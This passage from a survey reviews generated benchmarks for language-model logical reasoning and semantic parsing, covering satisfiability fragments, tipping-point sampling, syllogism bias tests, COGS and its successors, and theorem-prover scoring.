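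For the plain syllogistic, the network has two points per noun, such as "artist" and "not an artist". The sentence "Every artist is a beekeeper" adds an arrow from "artist" to "beekeeper" and another from "not a beekeeper" to "not an artist". The set is unsatisfiable if one of its "some" sentences combines two properties that the arrows make incompatible. For example, "Every artist is a beekeeper" and "Every beekeeper is a carpenter" form a chain from "artist" to "carpenter", so "Some artist is not a carpenter" cannot also be true.

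Pratt-Hartmann and Moss proved that the syllogistic stays in NLOGSPACE if it gains either transitive verbs or nouns like "non-artist", but rises to EXPTIME if it gains both. They also showed that no set of syllogism-like rules can derive every valid conclusion in the syllogistic with transitive verbs unless it includes reductio ad absurdum, in which one assumes the negation of the conclusion and derives a contradiction. When "non-" nouns are added as well, no such set works even with reductio. A test builder who wants labels for that fragment needs a more powerful method, and a general theorem prover is the obvious choice.

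Madusanka and colleagues themselves proved the NEXPTIME result for pronouns. In their article, they describe the fragment with transitive verbs both as the syllogistic fragment plus verbs and as the relative-clause fragment plus verbs. Both versions are in EXPTIME.

### Drawing sets near the tipping point

To generate a problem, Madusanka and colleagues' program takes five steps:

1. Choose how many sentences, nouns and verbs the problem will have.
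2. Draw that many nouns and verbs from lists of 156 professions and 70 transitive verbs.
3. For each sentence, pick one of the fragment's templates at random and fill its slots.
4. Translate the sentences into formulas.
5. Pass the formulas to the theorem prover Z3 and store its answer as the label.

With some choices of numbers in step 1, a model can guess the answer by comparing the number of sentences with the number of nouns. Five random sentences about a hundred professions will almost never contradict one another, while a hundred about five professions almost always will.

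Computer scientists knew this problem from 3-SAT, a standard puzzle in which each variable in a list must be set to true or false. Each clause specifies values for three variables, and at least one of the three must have its specified value. In random puzzles, as the number of clauses per variable rises, the chance that a solution exists drops from nearly 1 to nearly 0 within a narrow range. *Have Large Language Models Learned to Reason?* (Hazra, Venturato and colleagues, 2025) gives the tipping point as about 4.27 clauses per variable. Programs that solve these puzzles also take longest there, because with fewer clauses a solution is easy to find, and with more a contradiction soon turns up.

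Richardson and Sabharwal say they were the first to use this fact to find hard reasoning problems in English. They drew most of their 3-SAT puzzles from the region where the chance of a solution is between 0.4 and 0.6, then translated the clauses into sentences. One of their fragments has natural sentences such as "Every doctor who is not a philosopher is a baker", and the other has clipped rules such as "If carrot and not steak then apples", which one can read as constraints on a recipe.

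Richardson and Sabharwal compared their problems with RuleTaker, a 2020 dataset of facts and rules in simple English. RuleTaker's sentence forms can express NP-complete problems, but its generator seldom produced a hard one. Z3 typically solved its problems without trying out a single value. Two models trained on RuleTaker scored 97.5 and 98.7 percent on its own test. On problems that Richardson and Sabharwal generated in the same language near the tipping point, the two models scored 57.7 and 59.6 percent, where guessing would give 50. The complexity class of a fragment is therefore a poor guide to the difficulty of the items that a generator draws from it. They also checked RuleTaker's labels with a solver and found that about 1 percent didn't match the solver's answers.

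Hard problems are useful for training too. T5, a Google language model, got 86.4 percent of hard test problems right after training on ten-variable problems from near the tipping point, compared with 78.7 percent after training on problems from the whole range and 77.1 percent after training only on easy ones. But even the best T5 model did not learn a method that works for problems of every size. After training on problems with 5 to 12 variables, it scored 80.7 percent on hard problems with 20 variables, 61.4 percent with 40 and 51.8 percent with 50.

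### Fine-tuned models and the generator's habits

Schlegel and colleagues generated sets of 15 to 30 sentences from five fragments, choosing the number of nouns so that about half the sets were satisfiable. They fine-tuned three language models of BERT's generation on 60,000 sets per fragment and tested them on 8,000 more with different nouns and verbs. A model that always gave the more common answer would score between 52 and 55 percent.

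| Syllogistic plus … | Class | RoBERTa | Electra | XLNet | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "non-" nouns | NLOGSPACE | 86% | 82% | 61% | 76% |
| transitive verbs | NLOGSPACE | 95% | 96% | 89% | 93% |
| relative clauses | PTIME | 96% | 95% | 92% | 94% |
| relative clauses, including negative ones | NP | 91% | 91% | 60% | 80% |
| transitive verbs and "non-" nouns | EXPTIME | 79% | 82% | 62% | 74% |

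The averages run from 74 to 94 percent and don't follow the complexity classes. XLNet's low scores account for much of the spread, but the other two models also scored lower on "non-" nouns than on relative clauses, even though relative clauses belong to a higher class. The results follow negation more closely, since all three models scored highest on the two fragments that have neither "non-" nouns nor clauses such as "who is not a dentist".

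The way the program drew the sentences also made the EXPTIME fragment easier than its complexity class suggests. Only a fifth of the sentences in the two fragments with verbs contained a transitive verb. Schlegel and colleagues estimate that about 90 percent of the unsatisfiable sets in these fragments contain a contradiction among the sentences without transitive verbs. A model could do well on these sets with little more than syllogistic reasoning.

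Longer lists did not make the problems harder either. The proof of a contradiction used an average of 3.5 sentences in sets of 15 to 30 and 3.6 in sets of 30 to 45, so nearly all the extra sentences were irrelevant to it.

Proof length is a better measure of difficulty. Schlegel and colleagues used the prover Vampire, which reports the number of lines in its derivation of a contradiction. They compared contradictions with proofs of at most 12 lines to those with proofs of at least 42. Models trained on a broad mix of proof lengths recognised the contradictions with short proofs more often, by an average of 25 percentage points across the five fragments.

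In the fragment with positive relative clauses, models trained only on long proofs recognised 99 percent of the contradictions with long proofs but only 33 percent of those with short ones. This is evidence that length wasn't the models' only difficulty. They hadn't simply learned to answer "unsatisfiable", since they were right on 86 percent of the satisfiable sets. Schlegel and colleagues compare them to a bad student of logic who learns the proofs and not the principles behind them. The training data may also have contained cues unrelated to logic, because the researchers selected the contradictory sets by proof length but drew the satisfiable ones at random.

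Schlegel and colleagues also built sets around a planned contradiction to control difficulty more directly. They started with a chain such as "Every artist is a beekeeper", "Every beekeeper is a carpenter" and "Some artist is not a carpenter". Then they added random sentences and checked that these created no shorter contradiction. They made a satisfiable counterpart by reversing one link, for example by changing the second sentence to "Every carpenter is a beekeeper". All three sentences can then be true together, and the two sets look almost identical.

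After training on these constructed sets with chains of two to six links, RoBERTa scored 96 percent on chains of up to ten. But on random sets from the same fragment, it scored 54 percent, no better than always giving the more common answer. Models trained on constructed sets with transitive verbs scored 100 percent on larger constructed sets and 48 percent on random ones.

The failure with verbs is excusable, because the constructed training sets had only the most complex of about half a dozen kinds of contradiction in that fragment. In the terms of the Stanford group's fairness condition, the training data left gaps. The 54 percent result is harder to excuse, because the constructed chains cover every kind of contradiction in the syllogistic fragment. After training on both kinds of constructed set together, RoBERTa reached 88 percent on random sets with verbs, probably because most contradictions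 in those sets involve no verbs and the syllogistic chains were therefore relevant practice.

Transfer in the other direction was also poor. Models trained on random syllogistic sets scored 65 percent on constructed sets and did best on chains of two links, the shortest in the test.

### A ladder that does follow complexity

Madusanka, Pratt-Hartmann and colleagues reached a different result with their five fragments. They fine-tuned T5 and DeBERTa on 120,000 sets from each fragment. All the models in the article date from 2023 or earlier.

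| Fragment | T5 | DeBERTa | T5 trained on all five fragments | Average words per set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syllogistic with "non-" nouns | 88.3% | 89.0% | 86.7% | 83 |
| Relative clauses | 80.7% | 78.6% | 85.0% | 129 |
| Transitive verbs | 79.5% | 77.2% | 83.7% | 97 |
| Verbs inside relative clauses | 75.1% | 75.2% | 83.3% | 110 |
| Pronouns | 70.1% | 70.9% | 82.2% | 123 |

T5's accuracy falls at every step, from 88.3 to 70.1 percent, and Madusanka and colleagues conclude that computational complexity affects how well a model learns to reason. They add that it can't be the only influence, since T5's accuracy differs by more than four points between the two EXPTIME fragments.

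The choice of fragments explains part of the disagreement with Schlegel and colleagues. Their models did best on two fragments that have no negated nouns or clauses. Madusanka and colleagues have no equivalent fragments, because all of theirs, even the simplest, allow "non-" nouns. This keeps one source of difficulty roughly constant and makes other differences easier to see.

Sampling probably matters as well. Schlegel and colleagues limited sentences with verbs to a fifth of each set, whereas Madusanka and colleagues' program picks at random from all of a fragment's templates. With random selection, new constructions probably make up a larger share of the sentences, and more contradictions should depend on them, so each fragment would differ more from the one before it.

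Madusanka and colleagues also suggest that simpler fragments are easier because their problems are shorter. Their word counts only partly support this. At three of the four steps from simpler to more complex fragments, problems get longer as accuracy falls. But the relative-clause fragment has the longest problems and the second-highest accuracy. From relative clauses to transitive verbs, the average problem gets 32 words shorter, yet accuracy falls slightly.

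The amount of training data looks more important than complexity. When Madusanka and colleagues trained T5 on all five fragments together, 600,000 sets in total, the accuracy gap between the simplest and most complex fragments shrank from 18 points to less than 5. With 24,000 sets per fragment, accuracy on every fragment fell to between 68 and 74 percent. The researchers suggest that training on simple fragments helps with the harder ones because even a set with pronouns often contains a contradiction among its simpler sentences. If so, many items in the NEXPTIME fragment aren't especially complex, and the drop from 88 to 70 percent may largely reflect how much training T5 needs on unfamiliar sentence forms.

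T5 also failed to generalize to larger problems, as it had in Richardson and Sabharwal's experiments. When a set used more nouns than any in training, accuracy on the syllogistic fell from 88.3 percent to between 71 and 75 percent.

### Letting the model work it out

Madusanka and colleagues also prompted three models without fine-tuning them. Only GPT-4 did clearly better than chance. But the models had to answer with only the word "satisfiable" or "unsatisfiable", so they could not write out a search for a situation that makes the sentences true or for a contradiction. Llama 2 often gave some other answer. When the researchers changed the words to "True" and "False" and added an example, Llama 2 followed the format but still did no better than guessing.

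Hazra and colleagues let models write out their reasoning. They turned 3-SAT puzzles into problems about ordering food for a group. For instance, Jay likes nachos and ratatouille and dislikes pie, so he is satisfied if the order includes nachos or ratatouille or leaves out pie. The model has to find an order that satisfies everyone or report that there isn't one. Guessing is much less effective than in a yes-or-no test, because the model must produce the order.

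Near the tipping point, accuracy fell to about 10 percent for GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek V3. DeepSeek R1, a model trained to reason at length, did better on these hard puzzles than the other four did on easy ones. It was also nearly perfect on two simpler types of puzzle, 2-SAT and Horn-SAT, which belong to the same complexity classes as the syllogistic and the fragment with positive relative clauses.

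The other models did better on puzzles with many solutions, while R1's accuracy hardly depended on the number of solutions. The way R1 searched for solutions may explain this. In the examples of written reasoning that Hazra and colleagues read, R1 tried a value for one variable, followed the consequences, and went back to change the value when it met a contradiction, whereas GPT-4o made one choice after another without going back. R1's errors were often mistakes in keeping track of the puzzle, such as overlooking one clause out of 48 or treating a variable as settled after withdrawing its value. It also sometimes gave up before exploring every option.

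R1's search was less orderly when the puzzle was about food than when it was written as bare formulas. The logic is the same in both, so part of the difficulty must be in working out the logical structure from the English. The puzzles had at most ten variables, and ordinary solvers handle thousands.

### Translating, choosing and inventing situations

*LogicSkills*, the 2026 test by Rabern and colleagues, measures that translation step separately. Its sentences come from the two-variable fragment of first-order logic, in which formulas use only the variables x and y. Formulas can reuse a variable, so the fragment still covers sentences like "Every donkey saw every donkey that saw every monkey". Deciding satisfiability in this logic is NEXPTIME-complete, as it is for the fragment with pronouns at the top of Madusanka and colleagues' ladder. But each argument has only three to five premises,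 so the complexity class is again a weak guide to how hard the items are.

The generator uses Z3 to filter the arguments as well as to label them. It keeps only sets of premises that can all be true together. It rejects conclusions that are true in every situation, and conclusions that follow from a small part of the premises, since a model could reach those while ignoring most of the text.

All three tasks are parts of a satisfiability check. One task is to translate a sentence into a formula, which is the first step of the check. Another is to describe a situation that shows an argument to be invalid, which amounts to showing that the premises and the negated conclusion are satisfiable together. The situation may contain only three individuals, which Rabern and colleagues confirmed is enough for every item. In the remaining task, a model must pick out which of six conclusions follow from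 the premises. The table shows seven of the ten models.

| Model | Choosing conclusions: English | Choosing conclusions: nonsense | Translation: English | Translation: nonsense | Invalidating situations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 45% | 46% | 14% | 14% | 0% |
| Phi-4 | 73% | 80% | 57% | 51% | 14% |
| GPT-4o | 85% | 87% | 72% | 74% | 10% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94% | 96% | 79% | 76% | 13% |
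| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 94% | 96% | 76% | 71% | 42% |
| Qwen3-32B (reasoning) | 97% | 95% | 85% | 82% | 89% |
| o3 (reasoning) | 99% | 99% | 94% | 97% | 99% |

The two reasoning models differ from the rest mainly in the last column. Gemini 2.5 Flash chose the right conclusions almost as often as Qwen3-32B, but it could rarely describe a situation that made the premises true and the conclusion false. Across all ten models, 73 percent of the failed situations were well formed but did not refute the argument, usually because they made one of the premises false. Of the wrong answers about which conclusions follow, 58 percent included the correct conclusion along with others that didn't follow. Both kinds of mistake suggest the models had more trouble ruling out invalid conclusions than finding valid ones.

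*LogicSkills* can no longer separate the strongest models, because o3 scores 99 percent on two tasks. The best models in the 2025 *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning* experiments had already come close to perfect scores on simple syllogisms.

### Nonsense words and believable conclusions

An argument is valid or invalid because of its form, but a reader may judge it by whether the conclusion sounds true. "All cellists are musicians, and some musicians are left-handed, so some cellists are left-handed" is invalid, although its conclusion is believable. "All mammals can fly, and all whales are mammals, so all whales can fly" is valid, but its conclusion is absurd. If most of a test's valid arguments have believable conclusions and most of its invalid ones have absurd conclusions, a model can score well without following the logic.

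Nonsense words remove this shortcut because nobody has beliefs about the things they name. In *LogicSkills*, "A human chased a donkey that chased it" becomes "A borogove snicker-snacked a tove that snicker-snacked it". Both sentences have the formula ∃x ∃y ((Nx ∧ My) ∧ (Rxy ∧ Ryx)), so any difference in accuracy must come from the words. PrOntoQA, which Abulhair Saparov and He He published in 2023, uses invented categories such as "wumpus" for the same purpose.

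The two versions of *LogicSkills* gave nearly the same average scores, and the scores for any one model on any one task differed by at most 6.7 points. But this doesn't show that models ignore plausibility, because the English sentences describe things like Hazel kicking a donkey, which readers have no strong opinions about either. To measure the effect of belief, a test needs conclusions that readers already think are true or false.

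Psychologists have found since the 1980s that people tend to accept syllogisms with believable conclusions. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) reviews several studies that found the same bias in language models. In one, models choosing among conclusions preferred plausible ones whether or not they followed from the premises. Another found the bias beyond syllogisms, in arguments built from words such as "if" and "or".

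A 2026 competition, SemEval Task 11, measured this bias directly. Its dataset has 960 syllogisms in four groups, as *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026) describes: valid and believable, valid and unbelievable, invalid and believable, invalid and unbelievable. The organisers calculated a content effect (CE) from the differences in accuracy between groups and used it to reduce a system's score. *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) gives the formula:

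score = accuracy / (1 + ln(1 + CE))

If a system has no content effect, its score equals its accuracy. If both quantities are in percentage points, a system with 90 percent accuracy and a content effect of 10 scores only 26.5, while one with 80 percent accuracy and no content effect scores 80. The score therefore depends more on treating the groups alike than on getting a few more answers right. The formula also uses differences between valid and invalid arguments, so a system that answers "valid" too often loses points even if believability doesn't influence it.

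*FregeLogic* and *UFAL-CUNI* both describe systems that combine a language model with symbolic logic. Another entry, *SEF-CLGC at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026), reports that writing the problems in formal notation can reduce the bias. Notation works much like nonsense words, because it replaces a word such as "whales" with a symbol that has no real-world meaning to bias the model.

### When the model can use the prover too

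A language model that can run code could translate the sentences into formulas and call a solver like Z3, the same program that supplied the gold labels. The test would then measure almost only translation. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* excludes satisfiability problems for this reason. In most of its tasks, models write, check or repair proofs in a small formal language for which no ready-made program exists.

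Proofs also reveal errors that a one-word label would hide. Arkoudas and Batzoglou, who built the test, found that models often wrote proofs containing a false step and then rejected the same step when given it on its own. Even the best models did this, including on tasks where their overall accuracy was high.

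## COGS: a grammar that pairs sentences with logical forms

In semantic parsing, a model translates a sentence into its logical form, a formula that gives the sentence's truth conditions, as Montague's rules do. Like a written proof, a logical form can reveal errors that a label would not show. If meaning is compositional, a model that has learned the parts and the rules should also interpret new combinations correctly.

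Kim and Linzen (2020), in *COGS*, test this with a probabilistic grammar, in which each rule has a chance of applying. It generates English sentences from 403 common nouns, 100 names and 113 verbs. A program then converts each sentence to a logical form by rule. "A hedgehog ate the cake" becomes:

`*cake(x₄) ; hedgehog(x₁) AND eat.agent(x₂, x₁) AND eat.theme(x₂, x₄)`

The numbers are word positions, counted from zero, so x₁ is the hedgehog, x₂ is the event of eating and x₄ is the cake. The agent performs the event and the theme undergoes it. The asterisk marks "the". AND is the only connective, so the fragment has no negation and no "every".

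The training set has 24,155 items. Of these, 24,000 are ordinary sentences, 140 are single words with their meanings, and 15 introduce words that the test uses in a new way. "Hedgehog", for instance, occurs in one training sentence, as the subject. The test covers 21 types of generalisation with 1,000 sentences each. The table shows examples and the accuracy of a Transformer, the kind of network behind BERT and the GPT models.

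| What is new in the test | Training | Test | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| a noun's role | A hedgehog ate the cake. | The baby liked the hedgehog. | 31% |
| a sentence around a word seen alone | shark | A shark examined the child. | 17% |
| a verb's construction | The crocodile blessed William. | A muffin was blessed. | 99% |
| a noun as theme instead of agent | The cobra helped a dog. | The cobra froze. | 69% |
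| the position of a modifier | Noah ate the cake on the plate. | The cake on the table burned. | 0% |
| the depth of nesting | Ava saw the ball in the bottle on the table. | Ava saw the ball in the bottle on the table on the floor. | 0% |

Kim and Linzen trained a Transformer and two LSTMs from scratch. On new sentences of the kinds seen in training, all three scored between 96 and 99 percent. On the 21 types of generalisation, the Transformer averaged 35 percent, an ordinary LSTM 32 percent, and an LSTM that reads in both directions 16 percent.

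Eighteen of the types are lexical, meaning that a known word appears in a known structure, but the model has not seen the two together. *Compositional Generalization Requires Compositional Parsers* (2022) compares them to filling fixed templates. The other three are structural: modified subjects, deeper chains of prepositional phrases such as "in the bottle on the table", and deeper chains of clauses such as "Emma said that Noah knew that …". All three networks scored close to zero on the structural types.

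Much of the lexical failure probably came from stopping training too early. Kim and Linzen ended each run when results on familiar kinds of sentences levelled off. In *ReCOGS* (2023), Wu, Manning and Potts trained a similar Transformer for a long fixed period, and it scored 81.3 percent overall, which works out to about 94 percent on the lexical types. On the structural types, it still scored 0 percent for modified subjects, 0.4 percent for nested clauses and 8.4 percent for nested prepositional phrases.

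### What the notation contributed

Many formulas can express the same meaning, but COGS accepts only one string of symbols for each sentence. Wu and colleagues suspected that the choice of notation caused some of the failures, so they changed the notation and retrained the networks.

COGS splits a variable such as x₃ into three symbols, "x", "_" and "3", but only the number carries information. In the training data, "x" follows a comma 44,846 times, while "Emma", the most frequent name, does so 4,279 times. A model can therefore learn to write "x" after a comma even where a name belongs. Deleting "x" and "_" raised the Transformer's accuracy on names in object position from 74 to 92 percent for names it had seen only as subjects, and from 62 to 81 percent for names it had seen only in isolation. This may explain why Kim and Linzen found that names were harder for models than common nouns,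 a result that had puzzled them because names have simpler logical forms.

Numbering variables by word position also makes it hard to separate the effect of depth from that of length. A deeply nested sentence is long, so its logical form needs numbers that the model never saw in training and has learned nothing about. The longest training output has 153 symbols, while test outputs have up to 480. Wu and colleagues joined existing training examples together and renumbered the variables, which produced long outputs without deeper nesting. With up to 3,072 such additions, both the LSTM and the Transformer far surpassed earlier published results on nested phrases and clauses. Kim and Linzen's error analysis fits this explanation, since the model ended its output too soon in 90 percent of the errors on deeply nested sentences.

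Modified subjects were more stubborn. In training, phrases like "on the plate" only ever modify objects, so their variables have high numbers and never come first in the formula. Wu and colleagues tried several additions to the training data:

| Addition | Transformer | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0% | 0% |
| some objects moved to the front, as in "The box in the tent Emma was lended" | 19% | 8% |
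| the same, with "um" inserted at random | 21% | 9% |
| phrases with verbs, as in "A leaf painting the spaceship froze" | 25% | 55% |
| the same, written in the notation for prepositional phrases | 83% | 89% |

Wu and colleagues conclude that the variable names caused most of the failure, but the first two additions, which mainly shift the variable numbers, suggest a smaller effect. The large gains came only with sentences like "A leaf painting the spaceship froze", which also show the model that a subject can have a modifier. Part of the original problem was therefore a lack of training examples with modified subjects.

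### A rewritten dataset

Wu and colleagues used these findings to build ReCOGS, which keeps the COGS test sentences but rewrites their logical forms. In the new notation, "A hedgehog ate the cake" could become:

`hedgehog(7) ; *cake(31) ; eat(22) AND agent(22, 7) AND theme(22, 31)`

The event and its participants now have separate conditions, linked only by their numbers. The numbers are random, and the training set includes each original item with five different sets of numbers. It also includes the glued examples and the sentences with fronted objects or added "um"s. The scoring program accepts any consistent renumbering and any order of the conditions.

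Both networks still scored nearly 100 percent on familiar kinds of sentence and now had some success on every type of generalisation. But accuracy on modified subjects remained very low, at 13.4 percent for the LSTM and 4.5 percent for the Transformer. Restoring the position numbers raised accuracy significantly. The old numbering had thus made part of the task easier, because a model could copy a word's position instead of tracking which variable stood for which participant.

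Rewriting the logical forms can also lose meaning. Another group had removed all variables from COGS and reported much better scores. In their notation, "A zebra needs to walk" becomes `need(agent=zebra, xcomp=walk(agent=zebra))`, where "xcomp" marks what the zebra needs to do. Wu and colleagues point out that this formula is also true if one zebra needs a different zebra to walk. Some of the improvement therefore came from models no longer having to show whether both mentions refer to the same zebra.

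### Whether the training data settle the answer

A learner who has seen "on the plate" only after objects could reasonably conclude that such phrases can modify only objects, since many languages treat subjects and objects differently. On this view, the modified-subject test fails the fairness condition on held-out data. Jabbar, Condoravdi and Potts (2025) tested this view by comparing the modified-subject test with a task that models find easy, in *Distinguishing fair from unfair compositional generalization tasks*.

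In the easy task, the name "Paula" occurs in training only as a single word with its logical form. A Transformer trained on ReCOGS still interpreted "Paula" correctly as a subject 92 percent of the time. Jabbar and colleagues thought the model could do this because Paula's logical form has the same shape as those of other names, and other names occur as subjects. When they gave Paula a logical form shaped like a verb's, accuracy fell to 3 percent. When they instead removed all names from subject position in the training data, it fell to 22 percent.

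To make the hard task more like the easy one, they then added modified subjects to the training data, but only with the preposition "beside". Accuracy on modified subjects rose from 4 to 87 percent. Once the training data included some subjects with modifiers, the network could learn the structure and extend it to "in" and "on".

People may need less evidence. In a 2024 experiment, Najoung Kim and Paul Smolensky taught adults a small artificial language in which only objects had modifiers. The adults put modifiers on subjects more often than chance would predict. Jabbar and colleagues, discussing this experiment, respond that the adults already knew at least one language, while the networks started from nothing. Children, unlike the networks, also hear some modified subjects. In a corpus of speech to children, Kim and Linzen counted 13 modified subjects in declarative sentences and over 100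 modified objects.

Pretraining gives a model similar experience. After fine-tuning, the pretrained model T5-base scored 76 percent on the modified subjects in ReCOGS. Jabbar and colleagues therefore recommend pretrained models for such tests.

### Held-out words in the pretraining text

Pretraining creates a problem for the lexical types. COGS controls how often and where "hedgehog" appears in its training set, but a pretrained model's earlier data almost certainly included the word in every grammatical role. *Uncontrolled Lexical Exposure Leads to Overestimation of Compositional Generalization in Pretrained Models* (Kim, Linzen and Smolensky, 2022) compares this to testing whether a child can form plurals by asking about slugs instead of an invented animal, since the child may just remember "slugs".

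They replaced the held-out words in two ways. One was to invent spellings, such as "bahufowu", and check that they did not occur in T5's pretraining text. The other was to add entries to the model's vocabulary, so that each held-out word had a representation that pretraining had never touched. They also tested the same words in the roles in which the training data had introduced them. The results for T5-base were:

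| Held-out words | All 21 types | Lexical types | Same words in familiar roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| real English words | 83% | 96% | 97% |
| invented spellings | 64–69% | 74–80% | 70–78% |
| new vocabulary entries, set at random | 32% | 37% | 79% |
| new entries, set near the average of existing ones | 6% | 7% | 38% |

Kim and colleagues conclude that earlier work overestimated how well pretrained models generalise, by 14 to 19 points based on the invented spellings and by about 51 based on the new, random vocabulary entries. The last column suggests a more limited conclusion for the invented spellings. T5 did no worse with them in new roles than in familiar ones, so it had trouble with the strange words themselves, not with recombining them. With the new vocabulary entries, the change of role did cause many more errors.

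The new entries also reversed the usual benefit of pretraining. A smaller version of T5 scored 75 percent on this test without pretraining and 28 percent with full pretraining. Pretraining may have tied the model's handling of sentences to the word representations it already had. *The Validity of Evaluation Results* (2023) likewise found that replacing held-out words sharply lowered the scores of pretrained models but not those of models trained from scratch.

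Exposure to the words cannot account for the whole benefit, however. Orhan (2021), in *Compositional generalization in semantic parsing with pretrained transformers*, found that pretraining only on other languages, or only on program code, also improved results on COGS. Jabbar and colleagues think pretraining does no harm as long as the text contains no sentences paired with their logical forms. It is safe to assume that T5 meets this condition, since it came out a year before COGS. The assumption is much less safe for newer models, because the dataset has been public since 2020.

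### More structures and more notations

Because only three of the 21 types in COGS are structural, a model can fail all three and still score 86 percent. *SLOG* (Li, Donatelli and colleagues, 2023) added 17 structural types. According to *On the Role of Directionality in Structural Generalization* (2026), six concern depth of nesting, four involve modifiers moved from objects to subjects, six concern questions with words like "who", and one concerns which participant a relative clause leaves out. No Transformer, pretrained or not, exceeded 40.6 percent, while the AM-Parser, which has built-in rules for combining meanings, reached 70.8 percent.

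Later work suggests that a model can learn much of this structure. *Structural Generalization on SLOG without Hand-Written Rules* (Wei, 2026) reports 67.3 percent for a network that learns all its combination rules from data by repeatedly updating each position from its neighbours. The AM-Parser's scores have a standard deviation of 4.3 points, so the two systems are about equally accurate. Wei's network is a specialised design, and its score doesn't indicate how well a general language model would do.

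SLOG keeps the COGS style of logical form. Yanaka, Mineshima and Inui (2021), in *SyGNS*, included negation and quantifiers and wrote every meaning in three notations. For "One white dog did not run", two of them are:

- first-order logic: ∃x (white(x) ∧ dog(x) ∧ ¬run(x))
- variable-free notation: EXIST AND WHITE DOG NOT RUN

In the remaining notation, discourse representation structures, a formula lists the individuals in a situation and the conditions they meet. The training data showed every quantifier in plain sentences, but only one quantifier together with adjectives, adverbs, "and" and "or". The test combined these with the other quantifiers. A Transformer without pretraining gave the exact formula this often:

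| Quantifier seen with modifiers | Quantifiers tested with modifiers | First-order logic | Discourse structures | Variable-free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| one | two, three | 18% | 97% | 21% |
| one | all, every | 8% | 2% | 18% |
| two | all, every | 0% | 0% | 91% |
| every | two, three | 0% | 0% | 100% |

In the third row, the Transformer scored 0 or 91 percent on the same sentences with the same meanings, depending on the notation. The variable-free formulas for "All small cats chased Bob" and "Two small cats chased Bob" differ only in their first word. In first-order logic, "all" also requires ∀ and an arrow where "two" has ∃ and ∧. Yanaka and colleagues conclude that simpler notations make generalisation easier. Their first row doesn't fit that conclusion, since the discourse structures are more complex than the variable-free formulas but gave far better results. Similarity to the training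 formulas seems to matter more than simplicity.

When the training data included "one", "two" and "every" with modifiers, the Transformer scored almost 100 percent on the remaining quantifiers in all three notations. But no notation helped with nesting. After training on sentences with at most one embedded clause, the Transformer got exactly the right logical form for fewer than 1 percent of sentences with two embedded clauses.

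### Exact match and logical equivalence

Under exact match, a formula counts as wrong if it differs from the gold formula by a single symbol, even if the two mean the same thing. For example, "p ∧ q" does not match "q ∧ p". Renaming variables and ignoring the order of conjuncts, as ReCOGS does, fixes this in a fragment whose only connective is AND, but not in one with negation and quantifiers. "No dog ran" can be written as ¬∃x (dog(x) ∧ run(x)) or ∀x (dog(x) → ¬run(x)), and the scorer needs a theorem prover to show that the two are equivalent.

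A prover can also show what kind of mistake a model made. Given "Every wild cat escaped and ran", the SyGNS Transformer wrote a formula meaning that every cat was wild, escaped and ran. That formula entails the correct one but does not follow from it. Most of the model's errors on "all" and "every" were of this kind. For such sentences, 83 percent of its formulas entailed the correct one, but only 21 percent followed from it.

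Funakura, Kim and Mineshima (2025), in *A Theorem-Proving-Based Evaluation of Neural Semantic Parsing*, compared three measures: exact match, logical equivalence, and the overlap between the parts of two formulas. They used a rule-based program to produce gold formulas for sentences from SICK, an inference dataset. They fine-tuned T5-base and gave the GPT models five worked examples. "Standardised" formulas have their quantifiers moved to the front and their variables renumbered in a fixed way.

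| Model | Gold formulas | Exact match | Logically equivalent | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-base | original | 32% | 63% | 87% |
| T5-base | standardised | 67% | 69% | 88% |
| GPT-4o | standardised | 33% | 49% | 82% |
| GPT-4.1 | standardised | 28% | 47% | 73% |
| GPT-5 | standardised | 32% | 51% | 80% |

Standardising the formulas doubled T5's exact-match score but raised its rate of equivalent formulas by only six points, so most of the apparent improvement came from matching the notation. Overlap, by contrast, is too lenient. A formula that adds "high" to "jump" and one that turns the eater into the thing eaten both score 0.5.

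GPT-5's score of 51 percent probably underestimates how well it understood these sentences. Funakura and colleagues set its reasoning effort to the minimum, and five examples cannot show every naming convention. The prover treats "loud" and "loudly" as unrelated predicates, so a model that picks the wrong one fails the item. T5's two most common kinds of error were wrong predicate names and a wrong number of quantifiers. The second more often reflects a misreading of the sentence.

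The test for logical equivalence also depends on the gold formula being right. For "A man and a woman are sitting comfortably on the bench", the gold formula introduces one bench for the man and another for the woman, without requiring them to be the same. A model that correctly wrote a formula with a single bench would fail the test.

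## Generated and natural test data compared

The table sets the tests from the preceding sections beside SNLI and MultiNLI, the two large crowd-written corpora.

| Test | Source of items | Source of gold label | Size | What the designers controlled | Human check | Main finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FraCaS | linguists, by hand | the same linguists | 346 problems | topic; in one section, determiner and schema | seven French speakers, on a translation | one logical theory can account for 81% of the answers |
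| SNLI and MultiNLI | paid workers | a vote among workers | 570,152 and 433,000 pairs | the label each worker wrote for | four extra labels for a tenth of SNLI | a model can guess 69% of SNLI labels without the premise |
| HANS | 30 templates | the template | 30,000 pairs | word overlap | 95 workers (76%), three linguists (97%) | BERT almost always answered "entailment" |
| Richardson and colleagues' eight fragments | templates and a grammar | inference rules | 40,000 pairs | one phenomenon per fragment | none reported | BERT did badly, then reached 98% after brief training |
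| Stanford two-quantifier fragment | one pattern with nine slots | a theorem prover | 510,000 pairs in the 2018 version | which combinations occur in training | none reported | three networks fell from 96% on a random split to about 50% on a hard one |
| IMPPRES | templates and a detailed lexicon | theories of presupposition and implicature | 25,500 pairs | the trigger and the words around it | none reported | BERT accepted some presuppositions always and others almost never |
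| Madusanka and colleagues' satisfiability sets | templates, sampled near the tipping point | a theorem prover | 140,000 sets per fragment | the sentence forms allowed | none reported | T5 fell from 88% to 70% as the fragments grew more complex |
| COGS | a probabilistic grammar | conversion rules | 24,155 training and 21,000 test items | where each word and structure occurs in training | none reported | a Transformer fell from at least 96% on familiar sentences to 35% on new combinations |

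Of the seven tests that specialists built, only FraCaS and HANS have scores or answers from people. The other five rely on the argument that a correct specification makes a human check of the labels unnecessary. This is a good argument about the logic, but it doesn't show that readers give the sentences the meanings that the specification assigns.

### Labels that depend on the specification

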